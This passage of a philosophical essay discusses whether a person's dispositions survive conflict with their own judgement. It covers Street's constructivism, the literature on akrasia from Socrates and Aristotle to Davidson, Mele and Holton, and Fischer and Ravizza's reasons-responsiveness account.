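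On Street's account, Caligula has most reason to torture people. She accepted such results and tried to make them less shocking by asking readers to picture these characters in full. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes her discussion of an imaginary anorexic woman who values a trim figure above staying alive. Street supposed that long talks with the woman had revealed no illusions about the facts and no deeper value that made this one seem stupid, and concluded that we might then tell her to "go for it". Real people with anorexia are ill and usually value much that starvation would destroy, so our reaction to the example may come from thinking of them. Street defended the Tuesday man in the same way.

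In Street's Caligula case, no argument from Caligula's own values leads to the conclusion that he should stop. Her theory does not require anyone to encourage him, because what other people have reason to do depends on their own values. If we care about his victims, then on Street's account we have reason to restrain him, however coherent his outlook is. We can also condemn him. Williams thought it sensible to call a man cruel or selfish even if he had no reason to change, and objected only to the further charge that such a man must be irrational.

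Greif treats the Caligula case as an objection to Street because he thinks Street's view implies that Caligula's conduct would be right. But even if Caligula has reason to act as he does, it does not follow that the rest of us must judge his conduct right. Street's view still has a drawback, because it makes the truth of "Caligula has reason to stop" depend on Caligula's values no matter who is speaking. His critics therefore speak falsely when they say it. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends constructivism with non-indexical contextualism, a theory of language on which two people can contradict each other about a single claim while each speaks truly by the standards of her own context. Caligula's critics could then disagree with him and be right by their standards, but he would also be right by his, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks he is simply mistaken.

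A similar problem can arise within one person's life. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If he had no false beliefs at the time and none of his values conflicted with racism, Street's theory implies that he had no reason not to join. Greif concludes that the man's regret would be incorrect. The man can still condemn what he did by his current values, as we condemn Caligula, but he must give up the idea that his younger self could have reasoned his way out.

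Caligula is also immune to argument only because Gibbard imagined him that way. A cruel man usually has friends he wants to keep or a child he loves, and an argument can appeal to those attachments. Even someone no argument could persuade might change after a serious illness or after living for years among different people.

### When the agent's own judgements conflict

A defence based on coherence covers only coherent dispositions. The smoker judges that she has most reason to stop, and if this fits with her other judgements, Street would say that she is right. Street can also accept that the smoker is really making a judgement. Unlike Joe, who sees no reason to catch his train, the smoker agrees that she has a reason not to buy cigarettes, even though she buys them.

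Other smokers have conflicting values. Alex, an example from Street's work, values both the pleasure of smoking and his future health. Street says we should start from the values he holds most strongly, because they are more deeply his, and that he may be underrating his health if he has projects planned for his seventies. Greif objects that this rule is not part of what valuing is. A man who starts from his love of smoking and infers that he need not live long is still valuing something, however badly. Without the rule, Alex's reasons would depend on which value he considered first, and Street concedes that there would then be no fact about what his reasons are.

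Greif then supposes that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. Alex may be acting against his values, or he may have changed them. Greif argues that a constructivist cannot tell which, and so cannot say that Alex is mistaken. But if Alex still goes for check-ups and saves for those projects, he probably still values his health. Without such evidence, we may be unable to tell the two cases apart, but they could still differ.

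*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* presents a more general objection. A woman judges that she ought to have lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. She judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She affirms both judgements at once, knowing that she can't have both dishes. Street holds that openly contradictory judgements are not genuine, so neither gives her a reason. It seems to follow that she has no reason to order either dish, though both are cheap, filling and good. Most people would say that she has some reason to order each and is wrong only in thinking that either reason outweighs the other.

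Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement is deeper. Someone might judge that she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long life, when the chili contains nuts she is allergic to. The second judgement prevails because it is connected to much more of what she values. The two judgements about lunch are equally shallow, so depth can't decide between them. On Street's view neither is a genuine judgement, so neither "ought" implies anything, even that there is at least some reason for the dish.

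A more promising reply starts from the woman's coherent judgement that she ought to have lunch. Soup would be enough for lunch, so perhaps she has a reason to order it. This assumes that a person who ought to achieve something has a reason to take any sufficient means to it. John Broome objects that killing oneself would also end one's hunger, yet this seems to be no reason to do it. Defenders of the principle answer that it is a reason, but one so weak that it sounds false to mention it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that Street cannot comfortably say this, because most people firmly judge that they have no such reason, and an implied judgement they never consciously made would have to override that deeply held one.

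Street could make an exception for means the agent sees no reason to take, but it would then seem arbitrary not to extend it to necessary means. Extending it would mean that a woman who has to get to Rome at once, and does not realise she must fly, would lose her reason to go merely by judging that she had no reason to board a plane. Street designed her theory so that ignorance would not cancel reasons this easily.

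Schwartz and Velasco's version of constructivism can answer the objection, though they do not discuss it. They distinguish an agent's plans and beliefs from claims about her reasons, which only describe what those plans and beliefs support. They say an agent has a reason to do whatever makes something she values more probable. If she values having lunch, she has a reason to order soup and also a reason to order salad. Similarly, a person who wants to end her hunger has a reason to do so by suicide, and if she denies this, she makes a small mistake about what one of her aims supports. The mistake does not override anything she values, and her wish to live vastly outweighs the reason she overlooked.

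Schwartz and Velasco give a strict and a looser form of their account of "ought". In the strict form, an agent ought to do whatever she does in every possible world where her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans. If the woman plans to have only soup and also plans to have only salad, no such world exists. The condition then holds trivially for every action, so she ought to do everything, including setting fire to the café. The looser form ranks options by how well they satisfy her values. Soup and salad will tie, and Schwartz and Velasco say that in a tie she has to take one of them but doesn't have to take either in particular, which seems right for the choice of lunch.

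Ranking is harder when the conflicting values matter more. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexuality conflicts with her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection. He supposes that her sexuality is the strongest single value and each of the others is somewhat weaker. To say what she has most reason to do, Street would need to know whether several weaker values together outweigh one strong one, and the idea of valuing doesn't settle that. If the woman has no view about it either, a Humean may have to accept that there is no fact about which values she should give up.

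## The view that an agent can see the conflict and still act on the disposition

Many philosophers think a smoker can understand the case against smoking, agree with it, and still freely light another cigarette. If they are right, a disposition can survive a conflict with the agent's own judgment, and further argument would add nothing, because the smoker already accepts its conclusion. The oldest objection is that nobody ever freely acts against their own judgment.

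### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates complains that most people think of knowledge as a slave that pleasure, fear or love can drag about. They say a man may know he should not have another drink and have it anyway because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates tries to show that this explanation is absurd.

Plato's Socrates begins with what people mean by "good" and "bad". They call heavy drinking bad only because illness and poverty follow it, and they call surgery good, though it hurts, only because health follows. So "good" means pleasant on balance, and "bad" means painful on balance. He then substitutes "good" for "pleasure" in the claim that a man does what is bad because pleasure overcomes him. The claim then becomes that he does what is bad because good overcomes him, which can only mean that he accepts a larger evil for a smaller good.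 No one would knowingly make that exchange, so the man must have misjudged the amounts. Pleasures look larger when they are close, as objects do, and a skill of measurement would correct the mistake. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is simply ignorance, and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is bad.

On Socrates' account, the smoker overrates the cigarette in front of her and would stop if someone taught her to measure pleasures correctly. But the argument depends on the assumption that everything good is an amount of pleasure. If she were choosing between more and less of the same thing, it would be hard to see why the smaller amount would attract her. If a cigarette gives her something that extra years of life do not, she can rank it lower and still find it attractive. Socrates' prediction is also doubtful, since plenty of smokers know how much smoking shortens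 lives.

Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' theory plainly conflicts with experience. He observed that a man who gives way does not think the act good until passion takes hold of him. (The English translation published as Standard Ebooks' *Book VII* renders akrasia as "incontinence".) Aristotle explains that people can have knowledge without using it, as when they are asleep or drunk. A drunk man can recite the philosopher Empedocles, and a man in the grip of appetite can say that he should not eat the sweet, much as an actor says his lines. He has a general rule against tasting it, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and sees that this one is sweet, and appetite moves him to eat it. Passion disturbs his grasp of the particular case, and Aristotle concedes that Socrates was in this way right about knowledge in the strict sense.

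This complicates the claim that the smoker's habit persists, because a disposition counts as persisting despite a conflict only if the agent has understood the conflict. She may understand it at breakfast and merely repeat the words after dinner. However, Aristotle also distinguished two kinds of akrasia, and only the impetuous kind, in which people act before deliberating, looks like a lapse of attention. The smoker seems to have the weak kind, in which people deliberate, reach a conclusion and then fail to abide by it.

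Aristotle contrasted both with the self-indulgent man, who pursues every pleasure at hand because he is convinced that he should, and who regrets nothing. At first sight this man looks easier to cure, since he might stop if someone changed his mind. The akratic man fits a proverb that Aristotle quotes in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" Argument is the natural remedy for someone who is doing the wrong thing, but the akratic man already agrees that he should stop and continues anyway.

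Aristotle raised this only as a puzzle, and six chapters later he concluded the opposite, that the self-indulgent man is incurable and the akratic man curable. He compared self-indulgence to dropsy, which is chronic, and akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. The akratic man regrets what he did afterwards, and his view of how to live is still sound. The self-indulgent man has lost that view. Aristotle thought argument could not restore it, because people acquire their starting points in conduct from nature or training, just as mathematicians do not prove their first assumptions.

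The proverb is therefore right that argument won't help the akratic man, but he can still be cured through practice. Aristotle thought that akrasia due to habit is easier to cure than akrasia due to nature, and that impetuous people are easier to cure than weak ones, who give way to a slighter impulse even after a chance to think. Forewarning also helps some people, just as it is hard to tickle someone who is ready for it. Aristotle would presumably have had more hope for the smoker than for the Tuesday man, who has no regrets, like the self-indulgent man.

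### Davidson's three principles

R. M. Hare revived Socrates' denial that people knowingly act against their own judgement of what is best in the 1950s. He argued that "I ought to stop" answers the question "What shall I do?", so a smoker who sincerely accepts it also sincerely tells herself to stop, and therefore stops if she can. If she carries on, she is either unable to stop or does not mean what she says. Hare rejected the alternative because, if such judgements had no special link to action, judging an act best and not doing it would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another.

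The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to keep the link without denying that the smoker exists. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), he said that a person acts akratically in doing *b* if she does it intentionally, believes that she could do *a* instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered. He then set out three principles, which in substance are these:

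P1. Someone who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, will do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.

P2. Someone who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.

P3. There are akratic actions.

All three are plausible, but they seem inconsistent. The smoker judges it better to leave the packet shut than to smoke, so by P2 she wants to leave it shut more than she wants to smoke. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she leaves it shut if she does either intentionally. She therefore never smokes intentionally against her judgement, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else, which contradicts P3.

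Davidson's solution turns on the words "all things considered". When the smoker deliberates, she begins with judgements that are relative to a single reason: in light of the risk to her lungs, not smoking is better, and in light of the pleasure, smoking is better. These do not contradict each other, and neither tells her what to do. She can then make a judgement relative to *e*, the set of all the reasons she thinks relevant:

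In light of *e*, *a* is better than *b*.

An agent's all-things-considered judgement relates her reasons to an option, so it does not logically imply the unconditional judgement that *a* is better than *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Agatha Christie's detective Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

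*A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* explains that this lets all three principles be true. P1 and P2 concern the unconditional judgement, while the definition of akrasia concerns the judgement relative to all the reasons. The akratic agent makes the second kind of judgement in favour of *a*, but not the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* adds that, on Davidson's later view of intention, she draws an unconditional conclusion in favour of *b*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe someone who judges, in light of everything she knows, that she should leave a cake alone, but who bases her unconditional judgement only on its deliciousness and eats it.

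She does not contradict herself, but Davidson thought that she is still irrational, because she breaks what he called the principle of continence, which tells people to do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. The taste gives her a reason to eat the cake, but in her own judgment she has no good reason to eat it *rather than* leave it. Davidson said that such a person finds something "essentially surd" in her own behaviour.

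The solution explains how someone can be inconsistent without being confused, but it seems to leave out the most troubling cases. The philosopher Michael Bratman described a depressed man called Sam who is well into a bottle of wine, although he needs to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining look stronger and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike Poirot, who holds back because he may need more evidence, Sam appears to have already concluded unconditionally that abstaining is best. P1 and P2 together imply that someone who goes on drinking freely cannot have drawn that conclusion. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's description of the weak-willed agent, and that some accept that people can act against an unconditional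 judgement.

A defender of Davidson could say that Sam's conclusion is insincere or incomplete, and that the wine in his hand proves it. But then no behaviour could count against the theory, which is the same fault critics find in Hare. It seems better to accept Sam's report and give up one of the principles.

### Strong motives and compulsion

The American philosopher Alfred Mele in effect rejects P2. He holds that the strength of a person's desire may not match how much she values its object. One cause is closeness in time, because a reward that seems near can attract her out of proportion to the value she places on it when she reflects. Socrates also noticed that near pleasures have an advantage, but he thought their nearness distorts her estimate of their value. On Mele's account, a smoker's estimate can be accurate even while her desire for the cigarettes on the table is stronger than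 her desire for health.

This makes Sam easy to understand, but if a desire can drive someone to act whatever she thinks of it, the desire starts to look like an outside force, and she no longer seems to be acting freely. Akrasia is free by definition, so Mele's explanation risks describing compulsion instead.

Gary Watson, also an American philosopher, argued in 1977 against the usual way of distinguishing weakness from compulsion, which is to say that the weak person could have resisted and the compulsive person could not. Suppose the smoker could have resisted. If she chose not to, Watson thought, she must have changed her mind about what was best, so she was not acting against her judgement. If she tried and failed, it is unclear in what sense she was able to resist. He proposed instead that weak people give in to desires they could have resisted with normal self-control, which they have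 failed to develop. Compulsive desires are too strong for even a person with normal self-control to resist.

Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, replies that Watson relies on a "principle of closure of evaluation", on which a person's verdict on an action carries over to everything the action requires, and that this principle can fail. If it fails, the smoker can think it best not to smoke and still choose not to make the effort of resisting, and that choice would be her own. *Weakness and compulsion* also defends the common-sense view that compulsive agents are excused to the extent that they cannot choose what they do. *What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion* considers a distinction based on whether an action comes from motives the person identifies with, and so expresses something about her, rather than on control.

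Watson had earlier suggested another mark of compulsion. People who act on a desire normally want to satisfy it, but a compulsive agent acts only to make the desire go away. Some smoking is probably like this, but a woman who looks forward to her cigarette all afternoon and enjoys it is not just silencing a craving. If she also goes ten hours without one on a flight, and never smokes in front of her children, she evidently has some control over the habit. Watson could rightly answer that control on an aeroplane does not establish control after dinner, but if she abstains on enough occasions, it becomes hard to believe that she can't help smoking on the others.

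The dispute is more about whether the smoker is to blame than about whether her disposition persists. Watson and Mele both allow that she can understand the argument for stopping and still carry on smoking. They disagree about whether she does so with the kind of freedom people usually have in mind when they call someone weak.

### Keeping a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is different from akrasia. In the central cases of weakness, he thought, people "fail to act on their intentions", whatever they now judge best. The intentions that matter most are resolutions, which a person forms in order to hold out against inclinations she expects to feel later. Someone decides on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she knows she will feel lazy. She is not weak-willed if she stays at home because she has broken her leg, but she is if she stays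 at home out of laziness, even if she has persuaded herself by then that running is pointless.

Holton's answer was that a change of plan is weak when the person should not have made it. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) questions whether weakness of will has to involve such a norm. Holton had also claimed to be describing the ordinary notion, but he later withdrew this claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which reports experiments on how people use the phrase and tentatively concludes that it has no strict definition. People apply it by resemblance to typical cases, and several factors affect whether they do.

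The distinction is useful because it implies that ignoring a good argument can be rational. Suppose a woman gave up smoking in January. At a party in March, a friend argues that a single cigarette will do her no measurable harm. She can't find a flaw in the argument, and it may be sound. But she made her resolution when she was calm because she expected that cravings would make any argument for smoking sound better than it is. The resolution can't help her if she reconsiders it whenever someone offers her a reason to smoke. She can think about the argument the next morning and see whether it still impresses her.

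A resolution can be foolish. Holton imagined someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and who would do better to drink. A member of a sect might likewise resolve never to listen to critics, and then treat every sound objection as a temptation. Aristotle had a similar worry about obstinate people, who enjoy feeling victorious when they hold out against an argument. He said that they only look self-controlled, because people with self-control resist appetite but will give way to reason. Unlike the sect member, the former smoker meets this standard if she is prepared to consider her friend's argument at some suitable time.

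Holton's view also affects how to judge people who break their resolutions. The philosopher Alison McIntyre compares two people who break the same one. One admits that she still thinks the resolution was right, while the other decides at the crucial moment that it was a mistake. Both have failed in an attempt to manage themselves, but only the first is akratic. If akrasia is always irrational and changing one's mind is not, the second avoids the charge of irrationality by making up an excuse. McIntyre thinks this is backwards, since it takes some honesty to stay clear-headed about one's reasons while failing to act on them.

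If the two notions are separate, an agent may also show strength of will in acting against her best judgement, a possibility that Yao (2017) examines in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. For example, a runner who has decided that she ought to drop out of a race might force herself through pain to the finish. She would be acting against her judgement, but we wouldn't describe her as giving in.

### When the judgement is at fault

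In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to hand him over. Huck thinks that Jim belongs to Miss Watson and that helping him amounts to robbing her, but he doesn't turn Jim in when he has the chance. Jonathan Bennett brought the case into philosophy in 1974, and McIntyre later used it to argue that acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia) need not be irrational. Huck's judgement rested mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and left out his affection for Jim and much else that mattered, so he had better reasons for his action than for his judgement.

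Nomy Arpaly developed this line of thought in 2000 with a less dramatic example. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and decides to persevere. But her talents lie elsewhere, and the students who thrive on the programme are nothing like her. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking that she should stay. Arpaly holds that Emily acts rationally without knowing it. She calls a person's judgment about what is best "just another belief", and argues that quitting fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying would.

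Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still defective, even if things turn out well, because she drew a conclusion about the balance of reasons and then acted against it. *Weakness of the Will* calls akratic actions *subjectively* irrational, at least to some degree, because they conflict with what the agent herself believes it best to do.

Both sides can be right if one is assessing Emily's choice and the other is assessing how she managed her own thinking. They still disagree about how much her verdict should count when it is one belief against many. Arpaly's case is stronger if the feelings respond to facts that the verdict left out. Emily's restlessness is plausibly a reaction to work that does not suit her, and Huck's reluctance is a reaction to Jim. If Emily had quit because of a passing headache, she would have done the right thing by luck, and it would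 be strange to call her rational for it.

Aristotle discusses an example of this kind from a play by Sophocles, in which Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to deceive Philoctetes, but Neoptolemus abandons the plan because it pains him to lie. Aristotle praised him and denied that he was akratic, because his motive was noble. That reason seems insufficient if Neoptolemus still believed that he should carry out the plan. But the example does suggest that a critic who shows someone a conflict should not assume that the disposition is what should change. If a friend had made Huck see more clearly that he was breaking his own principles, and Huck had then followed them, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

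Some people have not made a judgment that they could act against. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, define an ambivalent person as someone who wants a thing and also wants its opposite, without judging either to be better. They contrast her with a recovering addict who craves a drug but has concluded that it would be best not to take it. Their main example is a person deciding whether to have a child. She wants to raise and care for someone, but she also wants her freedom and worries about the life the child would have.

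They argue that it is fitting to want whatever is good. Having a child would be good in some ways, and not having one would be good in others, so it is fitting to want both, and someone who felt only one of the desires would be missing something. Wanting both is not contradictory, because a thing can be good in one respect and bad in another, although it cannot be both best and not best. She still has to act, but she does not always have to decide which option is better, and she may remain ambivalent afterwards. The options may seem equally good or impossible to compare, or the question may be too complicated for anyone to answer. The choice may also change her values, leaving her no fixed standard by which to judge it.

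The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a divided person does better to side wholeheartedly with one of her desires. Feldman and Hazlett answer that taking sides may only make the rejected desire feel alien, so that she has to keep fighting it, or may betray a value that is really hers. Their defence of staying divided covers a smoker who cannot decide whether the pleasure is worth the risk, but not the earlier smoker, who has reached a verdict. A critic who told the undecided smoker that she was acting against her own judgement would be mistaken.

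### Akrasia that lasts

Philosophers' examples of akrasia are mostly single acts, such as a second helping or an evening of wine. A settled disposition to act against one's judgement is harder to explain, because the conflict seems likely to weaken either the judgement or the disposition over time. Aristotle compared akrasia to epilepsy and expected it to be intermittent. But a smoker who concludes every day for twenty years that he shouldn't smoke, and smokes every day anyway, seems to have a chronic condition.

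Davidson's and Mele's accounts both allow akrasia to persist, since whatever makes it possible once can make it possible again. Jonathan Adler has pointed to a difference between beliefs and desires that helps to explain how it can last. Noticing that two beliefs cannot both be true must weaken at least one of them, but noticing that two desires cannot both be satisfied need not weaken either. The smoker's craving can survive her judgment against smoking because a craving makes no claim that the judgment could refute.

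The smoker's judgement that she should stop is under more pressure to change than her craving is, because condemning what she does is uncomfortable and she can always end the discomfort by deciding that smoking is worth it. She may also change her mind for only ten minutes at a time, judging every morning that she should stop and every evening that tonight is an exception. Over twenty years this would look much like lasting akrasia, though she would never be acting against her judgement at the time. If she says while smoking that she should stop, that is some evidence that she is acting against her current judgement. Booking an appointment at a clinic or asking her husband to hide the packet while she is still smoking would be stronger evidence.

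George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, argues that such a pattern recurs because people discount later rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value rises very steeply as it gets close. On a simple version, its present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Take a reward of 50 that arrives in ten days and a reward of 100 that arrives in thirteen. Today they are worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and 100/14, or about 7.1, so a person prefers to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day the smaller is worth 50 and the larger only 100/4, or 25, so her preference reverses. Once the moment passes, she again prefers to wait for the larger of the next pair of rewards, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely without her learning anything new.

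Ainslie describes how people's preferences shift away from a larger reward. This shift is akrasia if their motivation changes while they still judge the larger reward to be better, which Mele thinks is possible. Ainslie also thinks that people can resist the shift by making personal rules, treating today's choice as a sign of what they will do on later days. A smoker who thinks that smoking tonight predicts a thousand more cigarettes has much more reason not to smoke than one who considers only tonight's cigarette.

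Addiction is the obvious candidate for lasting akrasia. Nick Heather counts it as a special kind, in which people consistently act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, pointing out that addicts often take drugs out of habit and without pleasure, which is unlike yielding to temptation, and that many try to abstain with enough effort to succeed at most other tasks. If Henden is right, some of the longest-lasting conflicts between judgement and behaviour are not cases of weakness of will, but they still show that a disposition can persist despite both the agent's judgement and her efforts to act on it.

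Habit can keep a pattern of behavior going after the pleasure has gone, but it can also help people resist temptation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the people who resist temptation best may be those whose habits seldom expose them to it, and outside support may do more for self-control than effort at the moment of choice. This agrees with Aristotle's advice to rely on training. A smoker who stops keeping cigarettes in the house makes it harder to act on her disposition, even if she has found no better argument for quitting.

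Other people may also help sustain a disposition. Stevens, reviewing *Against Better Judgment*, a collection on akrasia edited by the anthropologists Patrick McKearney and Nicholas Evans, discusses Ivan Deschenaux's work on caste in Nepal. Deschenaux found that treating Dalits as "untouchable" was so embedded in social relations that even people who disagreed with it continued to do it. The book calls this "endemic akrasia". Stevens doubts that the term fits, because such people may be following their judgement if they want to preserve their culture more than they want to treat others fairly. Similarly, a driver who obeys a traffic law she disagrees with is not akratic. Settling the matter would require asking a householder who turns a Dalit away whether he thinks he ought to let the person in, taking everything into account, including what the neighbours will do.

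## The view that it depends on how the agent responds to reasons

The smoker already agrees that she should stop, so telling her again is unlikely to help. Pointing out the conflict to the one-mile altruist might change a good deal, because he has never noticed that his giving conflicts with his beliefs. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. The altruist's failure so far is one of receptivity, and the smoker's is one of reactivity.

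Fischer and Ravizza had a method for finding out how an agent responds to reasons. They wanted to know when people are morally responsible for what they do, but a forecaster can also use the method to predict who will change.

### Changing the reasons and keeping the mechanism

The method starts with an action the agent actually performed and the mechanism in her that produced it, such as deliberation or habit. We then imagine the same mechanism in situations where she has sufficient reason to do something else, and consider whether she would recognise that reason and act on it.

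The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism uses an example to explain why Fischer looked at the mechanism rather than the whole agent. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he feels like it. Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon, will take control of Frank if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix came in and asked for some electric guitar, Frank would want to oblige, but Garcia would make him keep playing the banjo. Frank therefore cannot do otherwise, whatever reasons he has. Yet Garcia has not intervened, and Frank is playing because of his own thinking. To find out whether that thinking responds to reasons, we have to imagine Hendrix making his request with Garcia absent. Carolina Sartorio has argued that we can do without mechanisms, because the actual causes of Frank's playing include the fact that Hendrix made no such request.

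Fischer and Ravizza considered several degrees of responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, given sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. Requiring this for responsibility would be too strict. The smoker has sufficient reason to stop and doesn't, so she would not be responsible for smoking, and neither would anyone else who gives in to temptation.

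A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses a shoplifter who meets this condition, though few people would hold him responsible on that basis alone. The condition is too weak because the one effective reason might be bizarre. McKenna imagines a woman who would treat a man called Edward differently only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. Responding to more reasons of this sort would not make her any saner.

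Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate regular receptivity with someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose he would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless he could explain this, we would doubt that he was responsible for buying the ticket. So the situations in which an agent would recognise reasons must form an understandable pattern, though it may include a few mistakes. Some of the reasons must also be moral.

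For reactivity, however, they required only one possible situation in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They held that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any of them. They made no such claim about receptivity. On their view, a man may understand reasons that involve money and fail to see reasons that involve other people's feelings, but his ability to act on a reason he recognises does not vary with what the reason is about.

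### The man who would go out only for a fire

Alfred Mele challenged this view with the case of Fred, which Fischer and Ravizza (2000) quote and try to answer in *Replies*. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has offered him, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of raging fires. If one had broken out in the house that day, he would have gone outside and then on to the wedding.

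We can test Fred by varying his reasons for going out. If a nearby shop is selling carpets he does not need, he sees no reason to go and stays in. If his doctor wants to examine a lump on his neck, we may suppose he agrees that he ought to go, but he stays in. He also agrees that he ought to go to the wedding, and again stays in. If the house is on fire, he sees that he should leave and does. His opinions about what is worth leaving home for are sensible, so he is regularly receptive, and he is reactive in one case, the fire. He is therefore moderately responsive and, if he meets the theory's other conditions, morally responsible for missing the wedding. Mele thought this was the wrong result, since Fred is not responsible for his agoraphobia and only something as frightening as a fire would get him out.

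Fischer and Ravizza did not argue that the fire sets off a different mechanism, such as panic, and that we therefore learn nothing from it about the mechanism that kept him at home. That argument would be risky, because if every powerful reason set off its own mechanism, we could never find out how a mechanism responds when the reasons change.

They accepted instead that Fred is responsible, but denied that he is to blame. By "responsible" they meant that he is a suitable target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which leaves open whether his daughter should actually resent him. They thought he differed from a man who has a literally irresistible urge or whose brain someone else controls. They also thought that the drastic incentive he needs helps to explain why we should not blame him. In a footnote they added that Fred can respond even to the wedding, because an agent who can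 react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason.

It is hard to believe that Fred could leave for a wedding just because he can leave in a fire. The fire drives him out through a greater fear, which a wedding does not supply. Similarly, a tractor's ability to pull a car out of a ditch does not show that a pony could do it. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) challenges the same claim on different grounds, arguing that receptivity in psychopaths divides into at least two sub-systems, and that reactivity must then divide as well.

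Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, was willing to strengthen the requirement. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", whose outer spheres contain reactions too remote to make someone responsible, though he admitted that the borders might be hard to draw. He still thought that an agent who can react to one reason might be able to react to any, even if reacting to a particular one may be very difficult. McKenna points out that reactivity could be strong enough to exclude cases like Fred's and still be weaker than receptivity, but he agrees with Mele that saying how much weaker is "a tall order". *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza asked for. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, give equal importance to the capacities to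 recognise reasons and to act on them, and add that the agent's situation must have given her a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

McKenna also suggests, in a proposal he compares to one by Ishtiyaque Haji, that we keep the reason the same and vary what the agent believes about the circumstances. Fred's reason would still be the wedding, but he might believe that the streets were empty, or that his wife would hold his arm all the way. If he would go under some of these conditions, then the wedding itself can move him, which the fire example did not show.

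A graded notion of responsiveness to reasons is better for predicting what someone will do. Fred's family already know that he can leave the house in an emergency, but they want to know how strong a reason he needs and how much easier they would have to make the journey.

### Attitudes that follow judgement

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls attitudes such as belief, intention, fear and admiration "judgement-sensitive". An ideally rational person would have such an attitude whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it when she judged that there was not. Fred falls short of this ideal if he judges that the street is safe but is still terrified of it. Hunger is not judgement-sensitive. A patient who has to fast before an operation has an excellent reason not to eat but stays hungry, and nobody would call his hunger irrational.

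A phobia is an awkward case because fear is judgement-sensitive, but the phobic person's fear no longer depends on their judgement. It makes sense to ask Fred what he is afraid of and whether it is really dangerous, but his answers no longer affect his fear. Scanlon's definition describes what would happen in an ideally rational person, so Fred's fear counts as a rational failing, which hunger never does. But for predicting whether it will persist, his fear is much like hunger. Telling him the accident statistics for his street will reduce his fear about as little as telling the patient not to feel hungry would reduce the patient's hunger.

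The smoker's craving probably combines the two. Scanlon thought that a thirsty person has a dry throat and also takes the pleasure of drinking as a reason to drink. If cravings for tobacco are similar, the restlessness will not respond to argument, but the thought that a cigarette would be worth having might.

Another of Mele's characters, Phil, has come to believe that nobody is ever morally responsible, yet he seems to go on respecting some people and resenting others. Fischer and Ravizza doubted that he really could. They thought that someone who sincerely judges resentment to be unjustified, all things considered, may say resentful things and have similar feelings, but is "just going through the motions". If they are right, some dispositions could not survive a contrary judgement in anybody, rational or not.

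A woman may conclude that her late father did the best he could and still resent him for years. If she goes over the old quarrels at night and cannot bear to visit his grave, it seems too strong to say that she does not really resent him. Scanlon's weaker claim, that she would stop resenting him if she were ideally rational, fits her case better.

### Being unable to do otherwise and endorsing it

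Fred would be glad to lose his agoraphobia, but some people who cannot bring themselves to do something endorse being unable to do it. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when his accusers told him to recant. Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it and did not wish to be the sort of man who could. His limits came from what he cared about, unlike those of an addict who hates his addiction and feels overpowered by something foreign.

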